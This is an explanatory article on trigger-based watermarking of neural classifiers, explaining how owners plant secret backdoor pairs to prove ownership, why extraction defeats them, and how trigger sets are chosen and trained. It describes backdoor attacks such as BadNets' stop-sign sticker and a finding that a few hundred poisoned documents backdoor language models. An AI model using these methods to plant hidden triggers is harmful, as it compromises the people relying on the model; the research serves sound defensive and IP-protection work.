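# Watermarking a model with outlier input-output pairs, and why the model must be trained on them

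## What a trigger-based watermark is and what it is meant to prove

A trigger-based watermark lets the owner of a machine-learning model recognise that model, or a copy of it, from its outputs alone. The owner picks some strange inputs, assigns each an unexpected output, and trains the model to give those outputs. Each input and its assigned output form a watermark pair, and the full collection of pairs, which the owner keeps secret, is the trigger set. If a competitor later offers a model that looks like a stolen copy, the owner sends it the secret inputs and counts how often it returns the assigned outputs.

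Owners want such a test because a model is expensive to make and very easy to copy. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) notes the expense of collecting large training sets and tuning complex models. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) describes the seller's worry that a customer who buys a trained network could share it beyond the terms of the licence or resell it. Both papers study classifiers, which are also the simplest models for showing how the method works.

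### What a classifier does with ordinary and strange inputs

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and computes a score for each class, using its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Users read the scores as probabilities and take the class with the highest score as the answer. The experiments repeatedly use two image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour images, also in ten classes, one of which is "automobile".

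To train a model, the developer assembles a training set of inputs with their correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to bring its outputs close to those labels. A loss function L measures how far each output is from its label. If F is the network, Θ its weights, and (xᵢ, zᵢ) the i-th input and label, training looks for the Θ that minimizes the sum of L(F(xᵢ), zᵢ) over the training set. The sum is calculated the same way whether or not the labels are correct, so the algorithm fits whatever labels the developer supplies, and the watermark depends on this.

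A training set is a sample from the task distribution, which is the kind of inputs the developer built the model to handle, paired with their correct outputs. For a digit reader, these are images of handwritten digits and the digits they show. An input is out of distribution (OOD) if the task distribution would practically never produce it. A picture of a shoe is OOD for a digit reader. So is a handwritten 4 with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, although it looks almost ordinary. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a study of attacks on neural networks, reports that this corner is always dark in the MNIST digit images.

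An ordinary classifier cannot decline to answer. A digit classifier given a picture of a shoe still returns one of the ten digits, though none is correct. Adi and colleagues represent this mathematically by leaving the true labelling function undefined on such inputs. Customers judge a digit classifier on digits, so its owner can choose how it labels shoes, or digits that carry a bright pixel, with little or no loss of the accuracy that customers care about.

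### Two ways to steal a model

A thief may copy a model's weights after buying it under a licence, downloading it, or taking the file from a server. The copy gives the same answer as the original to every input, including the owner's secret ones. The owner can't reliably identify a copy by comparing files, for instance through a hash (a short code computed from the weights). Adi and colleagues explain that a little further training, known as fine-tuning, changes the weights and therefore the hash, while the model still classifies as well as before. Comparing files also requires the suspect's file, which its operator has good reason to withhold.

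Model extraction requires no access to the weights. Many owners keep the model on their own servers and sell only its answers, usually through a programming interface (an API) that charges per query. A thief collects unlabelled inputs, sends them to the model, records its answers, and trains another model on the resulting pairs. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than a hundred papers on such attacks and the defences against them, also uses the term for stealing a model's architecture or training settings. Here it means only training a copy on another model's answers.

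An extracted copy can be nearly as accurate as the original. On MNIST, Jia and colleagues extracted a model with 99.03% accuracy and obtained a copy with 98.79%. Their simulated thief already had the original training inputs and needed only the labels, an advantage a real thief may lack. The copy's weights are trained from scratch, so anything it shares with the original beyond the task itself must have come through the original's answers.

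Blocking extraction is difficult because a thief can send the same ordinary inputs from the task distribution as a customer. The difficulty seems inherent in selling access to a model, since the answers customers pay for are also the training data a thief needs. The owner can make each answer less informative by rounding the probabilities, returning only the top class, adding noise, or occasionally returning a random label. According to Jia and colleagues, all these measures make extraction less efficient but also make the model less useful to honest users. The measures may not stop the thief, since Oliynyk and colleagues note that in some cases the labels alone are enough to train a nearly identical copy. They also find that attackers can fool many of the proposed defences, and that others work only under specific conditions.

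Watermarking is meant to give the owner evidence after a model has been stolen. It does not prevent the theft.

### The watermark in three steps

For example, in an experiment on CIFAR-10, Adi and colleagues first created the secret pairs by taking 100 abstract images unrelated to the ten classes and assigning each a random class. One of the images got the label "automobile".

They then trained a network on the ordinary CIFAR-10 training images and the 100 pairs together. The network gave the chosen label for all 100 abstract images. It also classified 93.81% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 93.42% for a network trained without the pairs, so the watermark did not measurably reduce accuracy.

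In the last step, the owner submits the 100 images to a suspect model and counts the matches. This is black-box verification, because the owner sees the model's answers but not its weights. The share of matches on a marked model, or on a suspected copy of one, is the watermark success rate. The owner compares it with the false watermark rate, which is the share of matches on an unmarked model, meaning one trained for the same task without the pairs and without copying a marked model. In this experiment the false watermark rate was 7.0%, close to the 10% expected from random labels over ten classes. Eight matches would therefore give the owner no case, but 95 would be very hard to explain unless the suspect descends from the marked network.

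The inference holds only if the pairs are secret, because otherwise anyone could train them into any model. Jia and colleagues compare a watermark to a trapdoor function, a cryptographic calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse without a secret. Someone who has the pairs can easily check a model for them, but there are far too many possible inputs for a thief to find the pairs by brute force, even if the thief knows that the model carries a watermark.

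A successful test supports the claim that the suspect model came from the marked model, but it doesn't show how the operator obtained it. A customer's licensed copy would also pass, so the owner still needs a contract or some other evidence to show theft. The test also provides very little information. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) calls a mark "zero-bit" when it reveals only whether it is present. Marks that an owner reads from a model's answers alone are more often zero-bit.

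Adi and colleagues set out what such a mark has to achieve before anyone should rely on it:

- The marked model must be about as accurate as an unmarked one.
- A thief who knows the marking method, but not the pairs, must be unable to remove the mark while keeping the accuracy.
- Nobody may be able to prepare pairs in advance that would "prove" ownership of models he has never seen.
- Nobody may be able to pass off the real owner's mark as his own, even with the public information that others use to check it.

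A trigger-based watermark is easy to confuse with two other kinds. One is written into the model's weights and can be read only with access to them, whereas the owner reads a trigger-based mark by querying the model. The other is embedded in generated text or images and shows where a particular piece came from. A trigger-based mark identifies the model itself and leaves its ordinary answers unchanged.

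### From an attack to a proof of ownership

Security researchers already had a name for a network in this condition. A backdoor is a trained response to a trigger that leaves behaviour on ordinary inputs unchanged, and the trigger is the feature of the input that calls the response up, such as a stamped pattern or a whole unrelated image. Adi and colleagues give an exact version. Let f be the true labelling, T the set of secret inputs, and T_L(x) the label that the owner has chosen for a secret input x, always different from f(x). A model M has the backdoor if, for some small error ε,

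- on inputs that have a true label and lie outside T, the probability that M(x) differs from f(x) is at most ε;
- on inputs in T, the probability that M(x) differs from T_L(x) is at most ε.

A trigger-based watermark is a backdoor that the owner plants in his own model.

The technique comes from research on attacks. In *BadNets*, a 2017 preprint, Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays somebody else to train a network or downloads a finished one. A dishonest supplier can deliver a network that does well on all the customer's tests and misbehaves only when the trigger appears. In their best-known demonstration, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The journal version appeared in *IEEE Access* in 2019, with Kang Liu as an additional author and a new subtitle, "Evaluating Backdooring Attacks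 on Deep Neural Networks".

In both versions of *BadNets*, an attacker plants the backdoor and the victim receives the network. Neither version proposes a watermark. Both recommend that online model collections use digital signatures so that users can detect tampering, which is the closest they come to the question of where a model is from. *BadNets* supplied the training method, and others saw that owners could use it to watermark their models.

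In a preprint posted in February 2018, Adi and colleagues explicitly repurposed backdoors, treating the design of a watermark as the design of a backdoor. The same year, Molloy, Zhang and colleagues presented a scheme at the AsiaCCS security conference in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*. Jia and colleagues count it among the schemes that mark a model by adding altered examples to its training data.

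The second line of work begins with Jia and colleagues, who posted a preprint in February 2020 and published the paper at USENIX Security in 2021. They describe watermarks as "outlier input-output pairs" known only to the defender, and argue that the method is weak because the pairs are outliers. A thief who extracts a model with ordinary inputs never triggers the secret outputs, so the copy isn't trained on them and doesn't learn to reproduce them. On MNIST, an ordinary watermark had a success rate of 99.98% on the marked model and 0.31% on the extracted copy (both figures after subtracting the false watermark rate). Their remedy, the entangled watermark, trains the network to represent secret and ordinary inputs similarly, so that a model trained to copy the ordinary behaviour tends to reproduce the watermark too.

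The earlier work mostly addressed a different kind of theft. Adi and colleagues were concerned with buyers passing on models they had bought, and they tested whether the watermark survives when a thief fine-tunes a copy of the weights. Their formal definition of a hard-to-remove backdoor limits the thief's computing time, because anyone with enough time and enough correctly labelled data can train a clean model from scratch. Extraction is close to this excluded case, because the thief trains a new model on labels from the owner's model.

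A watermark can therefore survive intact in a copy of the weights but be almost absent from an extracted copy that does the task nearly as well. The two copies differ in their training, so the explanation must lie there. What must happen in training for a model to learn a watermark pair, and what does that imply for a model that was never trained on the pair?

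## Choosing the secret inputs and their labels

The owner's choice of watermark pair is the first factor in whether a model could reproduce that pair without training on it. A good pair is one that the marked model can learn and that an unmarked model almost never matches by accident. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a systematic comparison of watermarks for image classifiers, calls the second requirement "integrity", meaning that a model trained without access to the marked one must not carry the mark. Owners have tried many kinds of input and two main ways of labelling them.

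### Strange inputs and wrong labels

A pair can be an outlier in two ways. The input may be unlike anything in the task data, such as an abstract image sent to a digit reader. Or the input may look ordinary and have the wrong label, such as a handwritten 3 labelled "5". In the notation of probability, the task distribution produces an input x with label y at the rate

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

where p(x) is how often the input occurs and p(y | x) is how often it has that label when it does. If either factor is close to zero, the pair is an outlier.

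Adi and colleagues' definition of a backdoor requires the owner's label T_L(x) to differ from the true label f(x). Both cases satisfy this rule. The owner can give an abstract image any class, and a handwritten 3 any label except "3". The rule matters for the ownership claim because any good model gives correct answers, so a match on correct labels wouldn't prove ownership. Adi and colleagues' verification procedure therefore rejects a claim if even one label in the trigger set is correct.

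The security proof by Adi and colleagues also treats the two cases separately, and it gives an estimate of how many pairs an unmarked model will match. Suppose n₁ of the secret inputs have a true label but are given a wrong one, n₂ have no true label, there are K classes, and an unmarked model misclassifies a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The model can match a wrongly labelled input only by making a mistake, so it should match at most εn₁ of them on average. For inputs without a true label, Adi and colleagues assume that the model answers at random, which gives n₂/K matches on average. With 100 pairs, ten classes and a 5% error rate, the owner should expect at most five accidental matches if all the inputs are wrongly labelled ordinary images, and about ten if they are all abstract images. The lower figure depends on the unmarked model being as accurate on the secret inputs as on ordinary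 ones, and altering an image to make it secret can easily make the model less accurate on it.

Jia and colleagues' method has two versions. In the "in-distribution" version, they take images of one class from the task data, and in the out-of-distribution (OOD) version, they take them from a related dataset. In both versions, they add a trigger to the images and call the resulting input-output pairs outliers. The trigger makes the finished input OOD, so "in-distribution" describes only where the image came from.

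### Sources of secret inputs

The most common method is to stamp a pattern on ordinary images. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Model Watermarking*, write the operation as

x_wm = x · (1 − m) + δ · m,

where x is the original image, δ is the pattern, and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. A value of 1 replaces the pixel, and a smaller value blends the pattern into the image. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, a small white square in the corner of a 3 makes the marked model answer "5". The method also works on sound. For a model that recognises spoken words, they overwrote an eighth of each one-second clip with a sine wave, or stamped two squares on the clip's spectrogram (a picture of its frequencies over time). The choice made no difference to the watermark's performance.

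Molloy and colleagues proposed three families of input in 2018, which Lee, Song and colleagues call content, noise and unrelated in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Content inputs are task images with something meaningful added, such as a logo. Noise inputs are task images with noise added, and unrelated inputs are images from a different domain. An unmarked model will most likely still label a car with a small logo "car", so an owner who has trained their model to give a different label can tell it apart from an unmarked one.

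Adi and colleagues used abstract images that are also unrelated to the task, and sampled them at random so that they would be unrelated to one another. An owner can then reveal some of the pairs in public without giving away anything about the rest. Jia and colleagues took their OOD inputs from existing datasets, using photographs of house numbers (SVHN) for models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) for digit classifiers, and digits for clothing classifiers.

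*Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (Guo and Potkonjak, 2019) compares fixed collections of special images with patterns that the owner can stamp on any image. A fixed collection interferes little with the model's normal work, but it limits the number of test queries, and a set of, say, a hundred abstract pictures doesn't identify its owner. Adi and colleagues address the second problem with cryptographic commitments, which fix the secret pairs in advance without revealing them. A pattern provides as many test images as the owner wants and can encode the owner's identity. On CIFAR-10, Guo and Potkonjak wrote a 128-bit message into the colours of 64 pixels.

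The owner can prepare a logo or an abstract image before the model exists. Other schemes need a trained model to produce the inputs. Lukas and colleagues include Jia and colleagues' method in this group because it uses the model to adjust the images. A later scheme, MEA-Defender, mixes images from two task classes. Owners of language models use text, such as a rare phrase, as the secret input.

### One label for all inputs, or a random label for each

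Jia and colleagues give every secret input the same target class, so the network has to learn only one rule, "white square means 5", which also applies to stamped images it has never seen. Adi and colleagues assign labels at random, so no such rule connects them and the network has to memorise each pair.

Random labels make the false watermark rate predictable. Suppose an unmarked digit classifier answers "8" to almost every picture of a shoe. If the owner has labelled all the shoes "8", the model will match nearly the whole trigger set. If the owner has drawn the labels at random, the model will match about one in ten, whatever answers it gives, because the labels don't depend on the model. Adi and colleagues' results fit this. The false watermark rate fell from 7.0% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, to 1.0% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred.

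An owner who uses one target class has no such guarantee and needs to test the pairs on unmarked models first. But with a well-chosen target, the rate can fall well below chance, as Jia and colleagues often observed with their own pairs.

### When unmarked models give the chosen answer

Jia and colleagues illustrate a bad choice with a handwritten 1. The owner stamps a horizontal line near the top of the digit and labels the result "7". The stamped digit looks like a 7, so an unmarked model will also label it "7", and an owner who relies on this pair may accuse someone who trained a model honestly. They add that such triggers can also weaken the marked model.

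They take two main precautions. The target class must be semantically different from the source, so that an unmarked model would be unlikely to confuse them. They can also adjust each input against a clean (unmarked) model. They compute how the clean model's loss for the target class changes with each pixel, and then move every pixel a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(g(x), c_T)).

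Here g is the clean model, c_T is the target class, and ε is now the step size. The calculation reverses a standard attack, which would change the image to make the target class more likely. The owner takes large single steps because such changes carry over better from one model to another, and the result must hold for models he has never seen. The change doesn't have to be invisible. He alternates these steps with others that make entanglement easier, but takes more of the steps that push the input away from the target.

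Guo and Potkonjak reduce false matches by moving the pattern. They start with a population of random placements and generate each new candidate by adding the scaled difference between two placements to a third. The candidate replaces an old placement if an unmarked network classifies more of the stamped images correctly with it than with the old one. On MNIST, the unmarked network's accuracy on stamped digits was as low as 83.30% when a 192-pixel pattern was placed at random. After the search, it was 99.27%, close to the network's 99.46% on clean digits. Most of the pattern's pixels had ended up at the edges of the image, away from the digit.

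On CIFAR-10, the unmarked network gave the owner's label for 1.08% of images with the optimised pixel pattern and 1.27% of images with an optimised logo. For the pixel pattern, the search cut this false watermark rate by a factor of up to ten compared with random placement. For the logo, the rate was about half that of Molloy and colleagues' version. Guo and Potkonjak calculate that if the owner sends 20 queries and requires at least 15 matches, halving the rate makes an accidental pass more than 25,000 times less likely. The search used only one network, but the pixel pattern worked nearly as well on others, including five newly trained networks of a different design, where the rate averaged 1.15%.

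A fainter pattern would also lower the false watermark rate, but fine-tuning would weaken the watermark more. Guo and Potkonjak fine-tuned marked models on 1,000 test images, as a thief might. An earlier pattern, too faint for the eye to notice, lost about 74 percentage points of its success rate, while the optimised pattern, which has much stronger pixels, lost 0.29.

Choosing a distant target class can also make the watermark less likely to survive extraction. Jia and colleagues trained and extracted models for all 90 pairs of source and target classes on several datasets. For clothing classifiers marked with digits, the watermark survived extraction better when the average source image resembled the average target image, because similar images are easier to entangle. They found no clear trend for spoken words. An owner who wants both benefits needs classes whose images have similar raw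 values but which a clean model still tells apart reliably. Finding such classes requires testing, because a person's idea of which classes are similar may not predict either result.

### Errors around a wrong-label trigger

A watermark can damage a model even if test accuracy barely changes. Zhu and colleagues studied evasion attacks, in which someone slightly changes an ordinary input so that the model misclassifies it. They watermarked small image classifiers with four existing methods and searched for a single pattern that would cause errors on as many images as possible while changing at most 200 pixels, less than 0.5% of each image. They did not use the owner's secret trigger in the search.

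The pattern made an unmarked model misclassify 2.44% of images and a model with Jia and colleagues' watermark misclassify 83.20%. The watermarked model still classified 95.92% of clean images correctly, compared with 98.32% for the unmarked one. When the attackers tried specifically to get images from the watermark's source class classified as its target class, they succeeded 80.80% of the time on the watermarked model and 8.40% of the time on an unmarked one.

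Zhu and colleagues explain this as a shortcut the network learns in training, where a few pixels override everything else in the image. An attacker who looks for any small change that causes errors will tend to find a similar set of pixels, which doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. Keeping the trigger secret therefore protects the owner's proof but does little to protect the owner's customers from these attacks.

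Leaving out the pattern doesn't reliably solve the problem. One of the four methods uses mislabelled images with no common trigger, and the attack succeeded on only 12.28% of images. Zhu and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to the method's extra training on its secret images, which makes them harder to remove. They then treated the mislabelled images as if each contained a hidden pattern δ, and searched for the δ whose removal would restore the correct labels. Adding this pattern to new images caused many more errors than adding random noise.

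In another test, they relabelled unaltered images of one class as another and trained on them very frequently. In the extreme case, the CIFAR-100 model misclassified the entire source class, but its overall accuracy fell by only about 1% because the class is one of a hundred. An owner who checks only overall accuracy could easily miss this.

Zhu and colleagues extend their conclusion to every watermark that relies on memorised errors. Their attack experiments don't include Adi and colleagues' abstract images, which are far from anything a customer would submit, so the size of the damage there is less certain. The results for stamped patterns are hard to dismiss, though, and the trade-off looks roughly like this:

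| Input and label | Chance of a false match | Ease of learning | Visibility to a filter that rejects odd queries | Harm to the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern or logo on task images, one wrong class | About 1% with optimised placement; high if the result resembles the target | Easy, since one rule covers every image | Depends on the pattern; faint ones are easier to remove | Small loss of accuracy, but large weakness to evasion attacks |
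| Images from another dataset, one class | Unpredictable until tested on unmarked models | Easy, since the images have features in common | High | Little conflict with correct labels |
| Abstract images, random labels | About 1 in K | The network memorises each pair | High | No measurable loss of accuracy |
| Unaltered task images, wrong labels | Low, since an accurate model gives the true label | Harder, since similar images have other labels | Low | Errors on similar ordinary images |

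### Marks that do not depend on wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to give the secret inputs their correct labels. They use a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into images, to produce pictures that clearly belong to a class but that ordinary classifiers get wrong. The owner trains the model to classify these pictures correctly, and this unusual ability serves as the watermark. It no longer fits Adi and colleagues' definition of a backdoor, because the assigned label T_L(x) equals the true label f(x).

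This brings back the problem their definition was meant to exclude, because someone else's better model might also recognise the difficult pictures. Zhu and colleagues therefore generate an equal number of control pictures that the marked model gets wrong, and subtract the suspect model's accuracy on the controls from its accuracy on the secret pictures. An independent model, whether strong or weak, should do about equally well on both sets, so the difference should be close to zero. For unmarked models it was −1%, 0.2% and 0% on three datasets. The marked model had 98.00% accuracy on clean images, and the 200-pixel attack fooled it on 2.52%, about the same as an unmarked model.

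Medical imaging has a further difficulty, because a trigger that would be odd in a photograph may be normal in a scan. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *StealthMark* that endoscopy and ultrasound images often contain black borders, patches of colour, noise and printed text. These are all common triggers. If a real patient's scan happens to contain something like the owner's trigger, the marked model could give a wrong answer about that patient.

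Their method is for segmentation models, which estimate the probability that each pixel belongs to a region such as a tumour, then apply a threshold to draw the outline. When the trigger is present, the marked model slightly raises its lowest background probabilities or lowers its highest foreground ones. No pixel is meant to cross the threshold, so the outline stays the same. The owner detects the change with LIME, a tool that estimates which parts of an input influenced a model's output. On triggered images, LIME's map of these influences shows a pattern like a QR code. With SAM, a widely used segmentation model, Yu and colleagues report success rates above 95% on four medical datasets, and a loss of less than 1% on two standard measures of segmentation quality. The owner needs to see the probabilities, so the mark can't be detected if a suspect service returns only the finished outline.

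## Training the pairs into a network

Once the owner has chosen the watermark pairs, ordinary training can teach the model these pairs, because the algorithm fits whatever labels the owner supplies. The owner still has to decide how often to train on the pairs and at what stage.

### The joint objective and one training step

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, write the owner's goal as finding the weights that minimize

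mean of L(f(x), y) over the task data + λ · mean of L(f(x_w), y_w) over the watermark pairs.

Here f is the network, y is the correct label of an ordinary input x, and y_w is the label the owner has chosen for a secret input x_w. The number λ is the weight of the watermark pairs relative to the task. If the owner simply mixes the pairs into the training data, the ratio of watermark examples to ordinary ones sets λ. For example, mixing 1,000 watermark examples with 50,000 ordinary ones gives a λ of 0.02.

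The usual loss L is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the label. Suppose there are ten classes and the untrained network assigns each a probability of 0.1. The loss on a watermark pair is then −ln 0.1 = ln 10, or about 2.30.

The network computes its ten probabilities from ten raw scores, called logits, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each logit rises. For the chosen class, it equals the probability minus 1, or −0.9. For each of the other nine classes, it equals the probability, or +0.1. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the chosen logit and lowers the others. If a step of size 1 could act on the logits directly, the chosen one would rise by 0.9 and the others would fall by 0.1. The probability of the chosen class would then rise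 from 0.10 to 0.23, and the loss would fall from 2.30 to 1.46.

The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of activations, the numbers that earlier layers compute from the input. The gradient for a weight in this layer is the gradient for its logit times the activation it multiplies. A training step on a watermark pair therefore shifts the chosen class's weights towards the activations that the secret input produces. This also raises the chosen class's logit for other inputs with similar activations, but hardly changes it for inputs whose activations have little in common with the secret input's.

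The correction shrinks as the network learns the pair. When the chosen class has a probability of 0.99, the gradient on its logit is only −0.01. A pair that appears in no batch (the small group of examples used in one training step) contributes no gradient.

### What stamped images teach a network

Gu and colleagues tested whether this works when the customer specifies the network's architecture and the attacker can only set its weights. An attacker who could also choose the architecture could build three networks: one for the correct answers, one for the wrong answers, and one that detects the trigger and switches between them. In their scenario, a single ordinary network has to do all three jobs.

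They picked a random fraction p of the training images, made a stamped copy of each, gave each copy the label they wanted the network to output, and added the copies to the training set. Then they retrained the same architecture on the enlarged set. In some cases they had to change the step size or the batch size to get the training error to converge.

For MNIST, BadNets used a small network with an error rate of 0.50%. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels, stamped in the bottom right corner of the image. BadNets first trained the network to read stamped copies of one digit as another, and tried all 90 combinations of source and target digit with the single pixel. On unseen test images, the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of the stamped digits. Its error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above the baseline, and in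 some cases slightly below it.

A harder version, called "all-to-all", trains the network to label every stamped digit i as i + 1. The network has to recognize the digit as well as detect the pixel, because the wrong answer it must give depends on the digit. It failed on 0.56% of stamped digits and 0.48% of clean ones.

Gu and colleagues then moved to photographs of American traffic signs, with a system that finds each sign and classifies it as a stop, speed-limit or warning sign. Their triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note. The altered networks classified stop signs as speed-limit signs in 90.3% of cases with a yellow square, 93.7% with a flower and 94.2% with a bomb. Average accuracy on clean signs stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the baseline. But with the bomb trigger, accuracy on real speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

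In another variant, the yellow square made the network assign a random wrong class to any sign. This network classified 1.3% of the signs with the square correctly, compared with 82.0% for an unmarked network. The square alone does little to obscure a sign, so almost all of these errors come from the training.

Part of the effect also survived when the network learned a related task. Gu and colleagues retrained the random-target network on clean images of Swedish signs, which fall into five classes. They kept the early layers, which extract visual features, and trained the final layers from scratch. The resulting network classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of stamped signs correctly. An unmarked network retrained the same way scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the marked network and 2.5 points in the unmarked one. Amplifying the few neurons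 that respond only to the trigger by a factor of 20 reduced accuracy on stamped signs to 45.1%, but also reduced accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

That result may be enough for an attacker, but it gives an owner much weaker evidence than the original watermark. The new network has new classes, so its outputs can't be matched to the assigned labels. The owner can only measure an unusual loss of accuracy when the trigger is present.

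### Rules and memorised pairs

The digit network gave the attacker's label to stamped images it had never seen, so it had learned a general rule about the trigger. It learned this rule because each stamped 3 activates features of both the digit and the bright pixel, and a training step towards "5" strengthens the link from both to that label. The unstamped 3s, which are still in the training set with their correct label, reverse the change for the digit's features but not for the pixel's. After many stamped examples, the pixel alone is enough to make the network answer "5".

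Adi and colleagues' randomly labelled abstract images offer no such shortcut, so the network has to memorise all 100. Networks can memorise far more than that. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that standard networks, with their usual training settings, learned the assigned label for every CIFAR-10 training image even when all the labels were random. They were wrong on 90% of test images, the same as guessing among ten classes. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise, and the training error started to fall sooner on these than on real photographs with random labels. A likely reason is that noise images resemble one another less than photographs of the same kind of object do, so a training step on one image changes the network's outputs for the others less. That would favour using unrelated images over relabelled task images for a watermark.

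Hu and colleagues show that a watermark can reduce accuracy on ordinary images when the secret images resemble them. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on 250 rotated images from a single class, with λ set to 0.1. When all 250 had the same wrong label, the watermark success rate was 95.47%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 93.83% to 82.52%. With random labels, the success rate was 92.27% and accuracy was 91.55%. A fixed label makes the network more likely to learn a rule, and rotation is a much less distinctive trigger than a bright pixel in a corner that is always dark. The rule probably spread to unrotated images of the same class, since the loss of 11.31 points is roughly what a ten-class model would lose if it misclassified every image in one class.

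Hu and colleagues argue that there is a more general limit. A label from C classes can carry at most log C of information, and a correct answer already uses nearly all of it, leaving almost no room for an independent ownership signal. This argument is convincing for inputs that the model must also classify correctly. It is weaker for images stamped with a distinctive trigger, because the owner doesn't need the model to classify those correctly, and Gu and colleagues' digit networks lost almost no accuracy on clean images.

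### Room for a second behaviour

Both kinds of learning need spare capacity, the freedom to change a model's answers on strange inputs without changing its answers on ordinary ones. For example, suppose a simple digit classifier multiplies each of an image's 784 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. The bottom right pixel is always dark in MNIST, so its value is zero and its weight has no effect on any ordinary digit. The owner can set that weight high enough to change the answer whenever the pixel is bright.

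Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, develop this idea into a theory for two-class problems. They define the "memorization capacity" of a family of classifiers as the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that its members can label in any way while still agreeing with the true classifier on ordinary data with probability 1. For linear classifiers, the capacity is at least d − s if the ordinary data occupy only s of the d dimensions of the input space.

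An attacker can provably plant a backdoor if the memorization capacity, counted over the sets of images that the available triggers can produce, is at least one. If it is zero, no backdoor is possible. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k different triggers at once. The capacity is zero, for example, when ordinary data fill the whole input space and the classifier can only draw a flat boundary through the origin, because any change to the boundary then causes errors on ordinary inputs.

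The proof assumes a learner that always finds a classifier with no training errors, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would find one in a deep network. The evidence for that comes from experiments in which deep networks trained on random labels made almost no errors on the training set. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that these networks would have made many errors if they could represent only simple functions. A hundred watermark pairs use very little of such a network's capacity.

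### How many examples the network needs

Training on more watermark examples strengthens the watermark but can reduce accuracy on the model's main task. When Gu and colleagues raised the proportion of stamped images in the MNIST training set, the error on stamped digits fell and the error on clean digits rose. The attack already worked when 10% of the training images were stamped.

That figure isn't a minimum. Adi and colleagues added two secret images to each batch of 100 ordinary ones, so λ was effectively 0.02. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 500 batches per pass. The network was therefore trained on each of the 100 secret images about ten times as often as on each ordinary one. Four or eight secret images per batch gave worse results. They suspect the cause is batch normalization, which rescales activations by the mean and variance of the current batch during training, and by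 running averages of these figures afterwards. Extra secret images shift these statistics away from those of ordinary images and slow training.

The required share also depends on how the model learns. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) compared learning methods in hyperdimensional classifiers, an unusual type of model in which the effect is easy to follow. Such a classifier turns each input into a vector, here of 10,000 numbers, and stores a prototype vector of the same length for each class. It picks the class whose prototype is closest in direction to the input's vector.

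They trained these classifiers on 50 secret inputs with random labels and varied the exposure ratio, which is the number of watermark examples, counting repeats, divided by the number of ordinary examples. At a ratio of 1%, an MNIST model trains on each secret input about nine times per pass through the data.

The simplest learner goes through the data once and adds up the vectors in each class to form that class's prototype. At 1% exposure, it gave the owner's label for an average of 3.0 to 7.7 of the 50 secret inputs, depending on the dataset, which is close to chance. Two other learners go through the data several times and correct the prototypes only when they misclassify something. They gave the owner's label for an average of 47.7 to 50 of the inputs and lost at most 0.58 points of accuracy. Conventional neural networks did about as well.

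The one-pass learner adds nine copies of a secret vector to a sum of thousands of ordinary vectors and never checks whether it classifies the pair correctly. The other two learners keep updating on a pair until they classify it correctly, and they skip ordinary inputs they already get right. Training a neural network has a similar effect, because the gradient is large for a pair the network gets wrong and almost zero for one it has learned.

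More copies helped the one-pass learner only on some datasets. To pass the ownership test, it needed an exposure of 15% on MNIST and 7.5% on a set of spoken letters. On data from smartphone motion sensors, it needed 25% and lost a lot of accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST's clothing images, it failed the stricter of two tests even at 50%.

For learners that correct their errors, the number of examples may matter more than their share of the training set. In Manoj and Blum's theory, the number of stamped examples that guarantees a backdoor depends on the complexity of the classifier family and the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the amount of clean data. Their share can therefore be tiny. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) similarly reports that, in experiments on language models, 250 malicious documents were about equally effective from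 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Both results come from research on attacks, and an owner who controls the whole training set can include more examples.

### Marking from the start or marking a finished model

An owner can include the pairs from the start of training, or add them while training a finished model further. Adi and colleagues tried both, and at first the results looked the same. The network learned all 100 pairs either way. On CIFAR-10, the model marked later classified 93.65% of test images correctly, and the model marked from the start classified 93.81% correctly. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 73.67% and 73.62%, compared with 74.01% for an unmarked model. Marking from the start also worked on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images. The network learned every pair and lost 0.13 points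 of accuracy.

The difference appeared under fine-tuning. Adi and colleagues gave the simulated thief as many training examples and passes as the original training had used, and tried four methods:

- training only the last layer;
- training all the layers;
- resetting the last layer to random weights and training only that layer;
- resetting the last layer and training all the layers.

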